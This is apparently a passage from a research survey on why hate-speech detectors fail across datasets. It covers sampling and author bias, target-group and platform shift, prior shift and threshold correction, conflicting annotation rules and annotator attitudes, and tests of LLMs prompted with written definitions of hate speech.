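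Sampling choices also skew the field's datasets as a whole. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) notes that researchers have sampled more from far-right than from far-left communities, so most classifiers partly learn a right-wing style of speech. *From Languages to Geographies* found that most Twitter users whose posts appear in public English hate-speech datasets live in the United States or the United Kingdom. An encoder trained on these datasets therefore gets few examples of how people in India or Nigeria insult one another in English.

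A prompted LLM's score depends on how the target dataset was sampled, though not on how the source dataset was. A keyword search returns harmless posts that share words and topics with hateful ones, and LLMs tend to wrongly flag such posts as hateful.

### When a few people write most of the hate

Waseem and Hovy collected some of their tweets from a few prolific users. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account had written 1,915 of the racist tweets, or 99% of that class, and that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019) found that five of the dataset's 1,875 authors had written all the racist tweets still available, while the sexist tweets came from 527.

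Under a random split, tweets by the same person end up in both the training and the test set. An encoder can then do well on the racist class by learning one person's favourite topics and phrasing. Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found this problem in the two record-setting detectors mentioned earlier. Yin and Zubiaga report that two users had written 65% of the dataset's hateful tweets, and that both detectors had overfitted to the language of such users. Other researchers had also given their classifiers information about the author. They reported good results, but according to Wiegand and colleagues they had tested only on this dataset.

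Arango and colleagues allowed at most 250 tweets per user in each class, kept all of a user's tweets on the same side of the split, and added hateful tweets from Davidson to replace those lost to the cap. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020), which describes this procedure, also shows that Davidson has relatively few authors, since the 18,000 tweets still online came from 741 users, about 24 tweets each. A random split of Davidson therefore also puts tweets by the same user in both the training and test sets, though no single account dominates as in Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

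Arango and colleagues measured a drop of around 30 macro-F1 points on HatEval, which can't all be due to authors because HatEval also has different topics and rules. The concentration of racist tweets in one author causes a different problem for a zero-shot LLM. The model has no author to memorise, but its recall on the racist class is in effect measured on 1,915 tweets by one person.

### Separating target group, platform and time

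When a detector moves to another dataset, the group under attack, the platform, the period and the annotators usually change together. In *PEACE*, Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) changed only the group. They trained encoders on Facebook comments about one group in the FRENK dataset, which covers migrants and LGBTQ people, and tested them on comments about the other. They also trained the same encoders on four other datasets, from Gab, Reddit, Wikipedia and a mixture of three platforms, and tested them on FRENK.

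The second row of the table is a BERT already fine-tuned on HateXplain. ImpCon is trained to give similar posts similar vectors, and PEACE is a RoBERTa guided by separate models of sentiment and aggression. The scores are macro-F1, and the last two columns are plain averages over two and four tests, respectively.

| Encoder | Trained on FRENK, both groups | Trained on the other group only | Trained on another dataset |
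|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| BERT with HateXplain | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| ImpCon | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| PEACE | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

On average, scores fell by about 8 points when the target group changed and by about 23 when the dataset changed. The first figure is approximate because the study did not test an encoder on the same single group it was trained on, and because training on one group also leaves fewer comments to train on. Still, an unfamiliar target group seems to explain only part of the usual drop on a new dataset.

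The effect of a new target group probably depends on how people attack it. When trained on other platforms, the PEACE model made more errors on comments about migrants than on those about LGBTQ people, especially when the training data was the Reddit or mixed-platform dataset. Sheth and colleagues think this is because the hateful posts in those two datasets mostly attack individuals, as FRENK's anti-LGBTQ comments do, while FRENK's anti-migrant comments mostly attack a whole group.

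Encoders also need more than a few examples of attacks on a group to learn to recognise them. Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained four encoders to classify the type of hate in a tweet. When trained only on HateXplain's tweets, which included about 20 attacks on disabled people, none of the encoders identified any such attack in the combined test set. When trained on all the datasets, they reached an F1 of 74 to 76 on that class.

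The 23-point loss is an upper limit on the effect of platform in this experiment, because each platform came with its own annotators and definitions. The share of hateful posts also ranged from 20% to 57% across the datasets, and that difference alone changes macro-F1. Large drops can occur without a change of platform. The encoders of Antypas and Camacho-Collados lost 30 points or more on some transfers, although every dataset consisted of tweets. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of training on the Twitter posts in Measuring Hate Speech and testing on its Reddit comments, which were annotated with the same set of questions.

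There is less evidence on the effect of time. According to Antypas and Camacho-Collados, Florio and colleagues (2020) tested hate-speech models on different periods and found them brittle. Antypas and Camacho-Collados also collected 171 tweets from two awareness days in 2022, one on women's rights and one on homophobia. The encoders trained on the best single older dataset had macro-F1 scores of 51 to 59 on these tweets, while a model that never flagged anything would score 47. But the encoders' average scores on the older test sets were hardly better, and only 20 of the new tweets were hateful, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of time.

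Events can also create a topic that no earlier dataset covers, such as the pandemic, and TimeLMs had a macro-F1 of 10 on the pandemic tweets. It scored 49 after training on about as many tweets drawn from all the datasets, including the pandemic one, but flagging every tweet as hateful would give the same score. The new training sample also contained a larger share of hateful tweets, which makes an encoder flag more. The encoder no longer missed the hateful pandemic tweets, but this result does not show that it could tell them from the few harmless ones.

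### The share of hateful posts

Suppose that a detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, and that a share $\pi$ of the posts is hateful. Of all posts, a share $\pi r$ is hateful and flagged, and a share $(1-\pi)f$ is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first as a fraction of both:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $r = 0.80$ and $f = 0.10$, this gives:

| Share of hateful posts | Precision | F1, hate class | Harmless posts flagged per hateful post flagged |
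|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 12 |
| 0.29% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 43 |

The last row uses the share that Tonneau and colleagues found in ordinary tweets. AUC is the same in every row.

The same relation in terms of odds shows what a better detector would need:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

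Here $r/f$ is 8. If 1% of all posts are hateful, $r/f$ would have to be 99 for half the flagged posts to be hateful. At a recall of 0.80, that means wrongly flagging fewer than 1 in 100 harmless posts.

The table assumes that harmless posts are equally hard to classify in every row, which is probably too pessimistic. Harmless posts from a keyword search resemble hate speech more than ordinary posts do, so $f$ may be lower on a platform's full traffic than on a benchmark. But it would have to be much lower to offset a hundredfold change in $\pi$.

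An encoder's threshold depends on the source dataset because fine-tuning fits its probabilities to the share of hate there, $\pi_S$. If the target has a share $\pi_T$ and each class otherwise looks the same, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

$$\text{odds}_T(x) = \text{odds}_S(x) \times \frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

If an encoder trained on equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts gives a post a 0.90 probability of hate, the odds are 9 to 1. In a dataset where only 1% of posts are hateful, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 0.08. The post would be more likely hateful than not only if the encoder's output were above 0.99. Shubeli and colleagues and Sheth and colleagues both weighted the rare class more heavily in training. This makes an encoder behave as if its training data were more balanced than they were, so the correction must use the weighted share. The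 correction also assumes that the encoder's probabilities were accurate on the training dataset and that the texts themselves haven't changed, though the second assumption rarely holds on a real new dataset.

For a prompted LLM, there is no $\pi_S$ to put into the formula. Its score depends on its general training and the wording of the question, so a cut-off of 0.5 has no special meaning on any dataset. If the experimenter can read the token probabilities, they can raise the threshold, but to choose it they need labelled posts from the target or at least a limit on how many posts moderators can read. If the model only writes "yes" or "no", there is no threshold to adjust, and over-flagging can leave moderators with many posts that aren't hateful. For example, if 1% of all posts were hateful, under 2% of the flagged posts would be hateful at the rates estimated earlier for LLaMA-3 on HateXplain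 (99% of the hateful posts flagged and 59% of the others).

Prior shift explains only part of the cross-dataset gap. It can't account for the losses in AUC, and some of the F1 losses are too large for it to explain. On the pandemic tweets, 97% of which are hateful, a detector that kept a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 would have a macro-F1 of 0.54, but two of the encoders scored 0.10 and 0.13.

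### HatEval as a natural experiment

The tweets in HatEval's official training and test sets do not all have the same origin. According to *Towards Interpretable Multilingual Detection of Hate Speech against Immigrants and Women* (2020), the training tweets about women came from two earlier challenges on detecting misogyny. A detector trained on one set and tested on the other should otherwise face almost no shift, because both sets come from the same organising team and platform and follow the same rules. Their shares of hateful English tweets are also close, at about 42% in the training set and 41% in the test set.

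The labels attached to particular cues also differ sharply between training and test data. In *Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability*, Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (2020) found that all the training tweets with the hashtag #buildthatwall were labelled "hate", compared with about 20% of such tweets in the test set. Their detector, which combined three fine-tuned copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.49 on the official test set. When they pooled all the tweets and split them again at random, about 60% of the tweets with the hashtag were labelled "hate" in both the training and test sets, and the same method scored 0.73.

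DistilBERT scored 24 points lower on the official split than on the new one, although the tweets, labels and method were the same. A drop that large is typical of a move to a different dataset. The winner of the original competition, a support vector machine that used ready-made sentence vectors, matched DistilBERT on the new split but scored 0.65 on the official test set, a drop of only about 8 points. Fine-tuning the whole encoder may have made it easier for DistilBERT to learn what individual hashtags predicted.

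If the training labels are misleading, a model not trained on them should have an advantage on the official test set. Results from two other studies fit this. Scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the two teams cleaned the test set slightly differently.

| Model | Training on hate-speech labels | Official HatEval test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (zero-shot) | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 datasets, including HatEval | 56.8 |
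| Qwen3-4B | the same without HatEval | 52.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | none (zero-shot) | 66.8 |
| BERTweet | 13 datasets, including HatEval | 57.1 |
| BERTweet | Measuring Hate Speech only | 65.5 |

Edman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 36 datasets, which raised its average score over 17 tasks from 50.4 to 70.3 but slightly lowered its score on HatEval's main task. Leaving out HatEval's own training tweets lowered that score by another four points. On HatEval's second task, which asks whether a hateful tweet is aggressive and whether it targets an individual, fine-tuning raised the score from 33.3 to 80.0, so the difficulty is specific to the hate label.

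The encoders in Antypas and Camacho-Collados's study show the same pattern more clearly. BERT, RoBERTa, TimeLMs and BERTweet all did better on HatEval's test set when trained on one small dataset from another source than when trained on all 13 datasets, even though the 13 included HatEval's own training tweets and together were at least ten times as large as the small dataset.

Shubeli and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they ran both kinds of detector on both splits. They took a BERT trained on Davidson or HateXplain, fine-tuned it on labels produced by LLaMA-3, and then added 2,000 human labels from HatEval's training data. The scores are AUCs:

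| Detector | Random split of the training data | Official test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first trained on Davidson | **0.871** | 0.657 | −0.214 |
| BERT, first trained on HateXplain | 0.865 | 0.683 | −0.182 |
| LLaMA-3, prompted | 0.799 | **0.763** | −0.036 |

BERT trained on human labels beats LLaMA-3 on the random split but does worse than it on the official test set. LLaMA-3 used no HatEval labels, so its drop in AUC of 0.036 roughly indicates how much harder the official test tweets are. The rest of BERT's drop, about 0.15 to 0.18, probably comes from associations in the training data that no longer hold in the test set. The threshold and the share of hate can't explain the drop, because AUC doesn't depend on either.

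Much of the benefit of in-domain labels can therefore come from the detector learning how one batch of posts was collected and labelled. This knowledge may not carry over even within a single benchmark, and human labels help a detector on new posts only to the extent that those posts resemble the labelled batch. The LLM's AUC was moderate on both splits, so its advantage on the official test set comes largely from not having learned the batch's associations.

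The split doesn't show whether the tweets or the labelling changed. The test tweets with #buildthatwall may be milder, which would be covariate shift. But every training tweet with the hashtag was labelled as hate, which suggests that the annotators of the training set treated the hashtag itself as hateful. Antypas and Camacho-Collados quote a tweet that calls for Congress to be fired, complains about wasted taxes and includes the same hashtag. Their best encoder classified it as hate, but its human label is "not hate".

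## Differences in annotation: the same post with different labels

HatEval's annotators labeled the tweet about Congress as not hate speech, but annotators on another project could have labeled it hateful without making a mistake. Waseem and Hovy's guidelines, for example, count a tweet as hateful if it supports "problematic" hashtags such as #BanIslam, and #buildthatwall might well have qualified. This difference in how the same post is labeled is called concept shift, and it can come from the rules or from the annotators.

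A hypothetical set of 100 posts contains 30 that attack a group, 20 that are abusive without attacking any group, and 50 that are neutral. The source dataset's annotators label only the 30 group attacks as hate, while the target dataset's annotators also label the 20 other abusive posts as hate. A classifier that perfectly applies the source rule flags only the 30 group attacks. Under the target labels, its precision is 1 because all 30 are hate, but its recall is 0.60 because it misses the other 20, which gives an F1 of 0.75.

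In general, if $A$ is the set of posts that are hateful under the source rule and $B$ the set under the target rule, a perfect follower of the source rule scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

on the target. The formula is symmetric, so a classifier that perfectly applies the broader rule also gets 0.75 on the narrower dataset, this time with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.60.

Better language understanding can't remove this error, because the classifier already interprets every post correctly. A classifier that couldn't tell group attacks from other abuse would flag all 50 abusive posts and score 1.0 on the broader dataset. The 0.75 ceiling applies only to a classifier that follows the source rule, and a higher score on the target dataset may come from following that rule less well.

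Some of the loss is easy to recover by changing the classifier's threshold when one labelling rule is stricter than the other. If the classifier scores group attacks 0.9, other abuse 0.6 and neutral posts 0.1, its AUC is 1 under both rules, and lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 switches from the stricter rule to the looser one.

Changing the threshold can't account for HatEval's restriction to women and immigrants, because an attack on a religious minority can be just as vicious as one on immigrants. Suppose that only 15 of the 30 group attacks target women or immigrants. The classifier scores all 30 alike, so at either threshold it flags at least 15 posts that HatEval's rules exclude. Its F1 is at most 0.67 and its AUC is 0.91.

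### What the written rules say

An insult meant to humiliate members of a group can be labeled "offensive" in one dataset and hate speech in another. *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (2024) describes the rules for a large set of tweets from Toraman and colleagues. By its account, "hate" is mainly for threats, incitement and calls for physical harm based on a person's traits, while tweets that insult, humiliate or taunt a person or group are "offensive". Davidson and colleagues include insults meant to humiliate members of a group in their definition of hate speech. They explicitly rejected limiting it to threats and incitement because that would leave out much hate speech.

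The table applies four sets of rules to invented posts.

| Post | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | HatEval | Toraman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for violence against immigrants | hate | hate | hate | hate |
| Calls the followers of a minority religion stupid | hate | hate | not hate | offensive |
| Greets a friend with a racial slur | hate | not hate | not hate | normal |
| Says, without evidence, that immigrants drain the welfare budget | hate | unclear | hate | unclear |

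The labels in the third row depend on how each dataset treats profanity. Under Waseem and Hovy's rules, using a racist or sexist slur is enough for a tweet to count as hate speech. But according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson's crowdworkers were told to judge the whole tweet and its likely context, and not to decide based on any particular word, however offensive.

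The fourth row is about implicit hate. HatEval's rules cover portrayals of an ethnic group as a threat to welfare or as competitors for government resources, even if the wording is polite. But they exclude denying historical facts, as Yin and Zubiaga note in their comparison of guidelines. Waseem and Hovy's rules would probably cover a tweet denying a genocide, since those rules include blatant misrepresentations of the truth about a minority.

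Guidelines also differ on how to label attacks on individuals. *TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (2021) labels a gendered insult "abusive" when it refers to one woman and "hate" when it refers to all women. HatEval's annotators could label both as hate speech.

Yin and Zubiaga conclude that such differences create "essentially different tasks", even when the datasets have a lot in common. It is often hard to find out which task a study tested because, as Edman and colleagues observe, very few computer science papers on hate speech state the definition they use.

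### Who the annotators are

Two teams could follow the same annotation guidelines and still produce different labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without using slurs or swearwords. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

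People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave the five anti-Black posts lower racism ratings, with a correlation of −0.57. That scale statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in annotators' average ratings. The correlation was 0.53 for the belief that hate speech does harm, −0.47 for support of unrestricted offensive speech and −0.44 for conservatism. Race mattered much less. Black annotators rated the posts' offensiveness 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59, and the two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly, so recruiting a racially mixed group of annotators would not remove most of this variation.

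A second study, which was closer to how datasets are usually built, had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again tended to give anti-Black posts lower toxicity ratings, though the statistical evidence was weaker and political leaning was no longer significantly associated with these ratings. Across the two studies, more conservative annotators were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Changing the annotators can therefore raise toxicity ratings for one kind of post while lowering them for another, and no change of threshold would undo this.

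These are correlations among American crowdworkers, and the first study used only a handful of posts. The results still show that a post's label depends on which annotators accept the job.

Researchers can write detailed rules and ask annotators to apply them whatever their own opinions, or they can ask for those opinions. Röttger and colleagues (2022) called the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Sap and colleagues deliberately chose the descriptive approach, while Waseem and Hovy's list of eleven criteria is close to the prescriptive one. Founta and colleagues gave short definitions and based the final scheme partly on how crowd workers used the labels, so Yin and Zubiaga regard the result as a record of how the general public classifies such tweets.

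When annotators disagree under a prescriptive scheme, someone has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap, whereas under a descriptive scheme the disagreement is information about how their views differ. Sap and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators disagreed widely even when they had a written definition of hate speech.

### What majority voting does

Most datasets reduce several judgements to one label by majority vote, which can turn a modest difference of opinion into opposite labels. If a share $p$ of an annotator pool would call a post hateful, a panel of three drawn from it returns "hate" with probability

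$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Suppose that 60% of one pool of annotators and 40% of another would call the post hateful. By majority vote, a panel of three from the first pool would label it "hate" 65% of the time, and a panel of three from the second 35% of the time. With panels of 101, the figures are about 98% and 2%. Adding annotators therefore makes the labels within each dataset more consistent but also makes the two datasets more likely to disagree on such posts.

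The final labels don't show how much the annotators disagreed. A post that 60% of a large panel called hateful and one that everybody called hateful are both labelled "hate" in training, and the encoder's loss penalises low confidence in that label equally for both.

### Same name, different class

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, tested how well labels match across six datasets. They used FastText to turn each message into a vector, averaged the vectors of all messages with the same label, and measured the distances between these averages.

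Labels with the same name were sometimes far apart. Davidson's "hate speech" was close to HatEval's "hate speech" and to "identity hate" in a set of Wikipedia comments, but much further from the racist and sexist tweets of Waseem and Hovy. The sexist tweets were closer to the Wikipedia comments' general "toxic" label than to the "misogynous" label of a dataset made to study misogyny.

The method measures the messages' topics and wording, so it can't separate concept shift from covariate shift. Two teams with identical rules would get averages that were far apart if one searched for tweets about football and the other for tweets about immigration. If they instead labelled the same tweets under slightly different rules, the averages would be close together even though the labels conflicted.

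Fortuna and colleagues found that Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets were more similar to one another than the posts in any other class, and took this as a sign of a well-defined category. But one account wrote 99% of those tweets, so the similarity may largely reflect one person's habits.

In a second experiment, they ran Google's Perspective API on each class separately, using only the posts with that label and the posts labelled harmless. Perspective's F1 for toxicity was higher on Davidson than on the Wikipedia comments, although its developers also produced the Wikipedia set. This is weak evidence that the datasets' definitions are incompatible, because about 83% of the Davidson tweets counted as toxic, compared with 10% of the Wikipedia comments. Flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.91 on Davidson and 0.18 on Wikipedia.

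For hate speech, Perspective scored higher on Davidson than on HatEval, even though flagging every tweet would score 0.41 on Davidson and 0.59 on HatEval. One likely reason is that Davidson has a separate label for tweets that are offensive but not hateful, so Fortuna and colleagues could remove them. HatEval has no such label, so these tweets stay in its harmless class, and a toxicity detector flags them.

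Yin and Zubiaga report that in a later study of transfer, from 2021, Fortuna's team found that models generalised best for broad labels such as "toxic", "offensive" and "abusive", and less well for finer hate-speech labels. Yin and Zubiaga attribute this partly to disagreement about what hate speech is. That seems right, because two teams' ideas of offensive language probably overlap more than their ideas of hate speech, and by the formula above, more overlap means a higher ceiling. Broad classes also contain more posts, which tends to raise F1 regardless of the definitions.

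### How binarisation creates and hides disagreement

Researchers who convert several labels into two have to decide what to do with the middle ones. *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (2022) reports that the released Davidson data has 1,430 tweets labelled hate and 19,190 labelled offensive, which leaves about 4,160 labelled neither. The table shows four ways to convert these three labels into two. Its last two columns give the F1 of two hypothetical detectors, one that perfectly reproduces Davidson's "hate" label and one that perfectly detects anything hateful or offensive.

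| What counts as hate | What counts as not hate | Share of hate | F1, perfect "hate" detector | F1, perfect "hate or offensive" detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate | offensive, neither | 6% | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| hate, offensive | neither | 83% | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| hate (offensive dropped) | neither | 26% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| hate, plus offensive with at least one "hate" vote (other offensive dropped) | neither | 53% | 0.46 | 1.00 |

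The first two versions create a disagreement as large as any between separate datasets, although the tweets and the annotators' votes are identical. This disagreement can't be seen in the third version, which leaves out the offensive tweets. Both detectors look perfect on it, but nobody can tell whether a detector distinguishes hate from offence.

Shubeli and colleagues used the fourth version. A detector that matched the majority label of Davidson's annotators on every tweet would find only 30% of this class, because the majority labelled the rest "offensive". A detector of crude language could find the whole class with no false positives. LLaMA-3's high AUC on this version is therefore good evidence that it recognises abuse, but very little evidence that it separates hate speech from other abuse.

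Studies have handled Founta's "abusive" tweets in at least three ways. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) puts them in a single toxic class with Founta's hateful tweets and the racist and sexist tweets of Waseem and Hovy. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) puts them in an intermediate class called "offensive", because neither the definitions nor the annotators had distinguished "abusive" from "offensive". Wullach and colleagues discarded them. Founta has about 27,000 abusive tweets and only about 5,000 hateful ones, so this choice largely determines what a study using the dataset measures.

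Edman and colleagues merged 36 datasets and found only 75 examples (0.01%) where copies of a text from different datasets still had conflicting labels after binarisation. This is weak evidence that contradictory labels are rare, because a conflict can only show up if the same text appears in two datasets, and they do not report how many texts did. They also put hateful and offensive posts in one class, so their check could not detect disagreements between those two labels, which are the most common kind of conflict. For each of the 75 texts, they kept the copy labelled hateful or offensive, so the merged data follows the broader labelling rule in those cases.

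### Annotation errors and genuine disagreement

Some labels are wrong. The clearest errors contradict a dataset's own rules, so they are errors under any definition of hate speech. In the Wikipedia comments, "insult", "obscene", "threat" and "identity hate" are meant to be kinds of toxicity, yet Fortuna and colleagues found that 301 comments labelled as insults and 54 labelled as identity hate were not labelled toxic.

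Chance produces other errors. Suppose again that 60% of a pool would call a post hateful. Two panels of three from that pool, following the same rules, would give the post different labels 46% of the time. For a post that 90% would call hateful, they would differ 5% of the time. This noise shrinks as panels grow, but a difference between pools or rulebooks remains. Relabelling a sample with fresh annotators from both pools would measure both, but it costs money and few teams do it.

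Without such a test, researchers may dismiss any label they disagree with as noise. Girón and colleagues discuss five comments from Measuring Hate Speech on which their checklist method and a fine-tuned LLM disagreed, and they blame the annotation for several of the disagreements. In one comment, the writer uses the n-word and calls the people it refers to dirty. The dataset's label is "not hate", which Girón and colleagues call a clear misannotation.

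They may be right, but the grammar of the comment suggests African American English, in which the word often refers casually to people in general. The raters may have read the comment as a Black writer's complaint about how some people behave. The method also gave only a 0.60 probability that the comment was hateful, based on the labels of training comments with the same pattern of checklist answers. About four in ten of those comments were labeled "not hate", so the label on this one was hardly an isolated slip.

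The other cases are also hard to judge. A song lyric with slurs and violence is labelled "hate", and Girón and colleagues object that quoting a lyric doesn't endorse it. That is sensible, but other moderators might remove the lyric anyway. In a fifth comment, the writer calls readers lunatics and asks who would protect their pride parade from armed Muslims. The label is "not hate", but Girón and colleagues consider the comment implicit hate, and the checklist's probability was 0.57. They also criticise a positive label on a personal insult that targets no group, but their table lists that label as negative, which agrees with the checklist. The five examples were hand-picked and judged by the people whose method is being tested, so they can't establish how often the dataset is wrong.

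Weber and colleagues' recheck of German newspaper comments was more convincing because three annotators made the decisions, but it still replaced one panel's judgement with another's.

### Should a detector reproduce the labels?

There is a good argument that a detector should follow the labels of the dataset it is tested on. No definition of hate speech is neutral, and platforms choose different ones. According to Girón and colleagues' comparison of policies, X lists age and disease among the protected characteristics, while Reddit's policy refers to marginalised or vulnerable groups. On this view, a dataset's labels express a policy, and a detector that applies a different definition has failed, even if that definition is reasonable. Girón and colleagues accept this when they explain why their decision tree learns from each dataset's labels. They write that a fixed rule would impose a definition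 that might not fit a given dataset.

The opposing view is that low agreement with the labels may come from flaws in the dataset. Fortuna and colleagues criticise Davidson's definitions as vague and ask who is supposed to find an "offensive" tweet offensive. A detector can't be expected to reproduce distinctions that the annotators couldn't draw. Girón and colleagues also take this side when they discuss the five comments, praising their checklist for applying a stable definition instead of following the labels. It is hard to hold both positions without an independent way to tell a labelling policy from a labelling mistake.

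Taken alone, the second view also makes a detector nearly impossible to criticise. LLaMA-3, for example, flagged many HateXplain posts that the annotators had not called hateful. A critic could say that the model over-flags, but a defender could explain the same disagreement by saying that the annotators were too lenient, or that the prompt asked about offensive language and the model answered correctly.

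The first view seems right about written rules but wrong about raw labels. A platform has reason to want its policy on slurs or on attacks against individuals applied as written, but not to want a detector that reproduces the racial attitudes of whoever labelled the training data, or a two-to-one vote by annotators on a borderline post. Shubeli and colleagues warn that benchmark labels are not universal definitions of hate, and cite research where disagreement between annotators reflected legitimate differences of interpretation. For such posts, the share of annotators who said "hate" would be a fairer target than a single label, and a detector that gives a post 0.6 when 60% of annotators call it hateful is correct.

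### How LLM biases differ from human ones

A prompted LLM doesn't learn the source annotators' opinions, but it has its own biases. Giorgi and colleagues compared human and LLM annotations of hate speech in 2025. Girón and colleagues summarise the research as showing that people and LLMs are both systematically biased, but in different ways. People's labels vary with their demographic background and the groups they belong to, while LLMs' biases come from their training data and from the training that aligns them with their developers' aims.

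Human bias varies from person to person, so a team that finds its annotators too tolerant of anti-Black posts can recruit others, and a varied panel will at least reveal the disagreement. Asking one LLM the same question a hundred times, by contrast, repeats the same bias. Switching between models helps only where their biases differ, and the four models that Wang and Song tested in 2026 made many of the same errors.

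A model that labels posts consistently can still reflect human opinion. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts agreed more with the ratings of participants who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs than with the ratings of those who scored low. Perspective is a trained classifier rather than a prompted LLM, but LLMs also learn from text and feedback that people produced.

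When researchers use an LLM to look for annotation errors, a recheck limited to posts where the model and the annotators disagree, like the one on the German comments, can find only human errors that the model doesn't share. If both had the same bias against a dialect, they would agree on the wrong label, and nobody would look at the post again.

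## Writing the definition into the prompt

To stop an encoder from counting insults against men as hate speech, a platform has to relabel its training posts and fine-tune the model again. With an instruction-tuned LLM, it can change a sentence in the prompt instead. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) draws the same contrast between models that are given the policy and conventional classifiers, which have to infer it from labelled examples.

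In tests so far, adding a definition to the prompt changes some of an LLM's labels, but it leaves most of the mismatch from concept shift in place and often lowers the score. If LLMs reliably followed definitions, concept shift would have little effect on them, because the user could paste in the target dataset's rules. Most of the tests used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so they may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

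### One post under two rules

*The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested definitions from laws, platform policies and a research framework. One of the test sentences was "Men are a pest."

Croatian law punishes public incitement to violence or hatred against a group because of a characteristic such as gender, regardless of the group's power. Under this definition, Bunovska labels the sentence "hate". Reddit's rule also mentions gender, but it protects only "marginalized or vulnerable" groups. Under this rule, Bunovska treats men as a dominant group and labels the sentence "not hate". Both labels are open to dispute, since a Croatian court might not consider the four-word sentence incitement, and Reddit's rule doesn't mention men.

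Flan-T5-XL and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 both classified the sentence as hate speech when given no definition and when given the Croatian law. When given Reddit's rule, Flan-T5 switched to "not hate", but Qwen did not. Flan-T5 also switched when given Meta's policy, which covers attacks based on sex and has no exemption for men, so its correct answer under Reddit's rule is weak evidence that it applied that rule's exemption.

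Bunovska ran the same test on 3,634 sentences from an extended HateCheck and relabelled them under each of six definitions. This tests whether a model follows a definition better than an ordinary benchmark does, because the correct answer changes with the definition. Bulgarian law, for example, covers race, nationality, ethnic origin and religion, but not gender or sexual orientation. Judged by that law, Flan-T5 mislabelled about 1,774 sentences when the prompt contained no definition. Adding the law to the prompt corrected about 327 of these errors (18%) and caused 31 new ones. For Qwen, it corrected only 8% of the errors.

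No definition raised either model's F1 by more than 0.05. The false positive rate changed more, and Flan-T5's fell from 0.54 to 0.39 when the prompt included Reddit's rule.

### Definitions built from parts

Roy and colleagues had already put definitions into prompts in 2023, with mixed results: scores rose on some datasets and fell on others. That summary comes from Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, who set out to test which parts of a definition matter. They collected 20 definitions, 13 from research, three from platforms, two from official documents and two from chatbots, and split them into 14 elements in three layers:

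| Layer | Elements |
|---|---|
| Foundational | form of communication; target; problematic content; the attributes that motivate the attack |
| Extended | fuller descriptions of the communication, the target and the content; a list of attributes such as race and religion |
| Accessory | consequences for society; consequences for individuals; exceptions; implicit hate; examples; references to laws |

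The four foundational elements form a base definition of hate speech as content that conveys malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual, motivated by inherent characteristics attributed to the group. Without the part about characteristics, the definition would cover offensive language in general. Each element always has the same wording, so two prompts differ only in which elements they include. For the prompts, Melis and colleagues merged the two kinds of consequences and left out examples and laws.

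The first eight definitions combined the base definition with every combination of the fuller descriptions. Eight more added the list of attributes to the best of these for each model and dataset, along with every combination of consequences, exceptions and implicit hate. For comparison, one prompt had no definition and another used the dataset's own. The model always had to answer 1 or 0.

The models were Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL. The test data were 3,901 texts each from HateCheck, Measuring Hate Speech and *Learning from the Worst*, the collection that other studies call Dynabench. About 68% of the texts in each set were hateful. The scores are macro-F1:

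| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of 16 constructed definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3 | **84.8** | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | **81.7** |
| | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | **76.3** |
| Dynabench | Llama-3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | **74.2** |
| | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | **62.2** |
| | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | **64.2** |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama-3 | **75.9** | 74.2 | 74.7 |
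| | Mistral | **79.1** | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | **75.5** |

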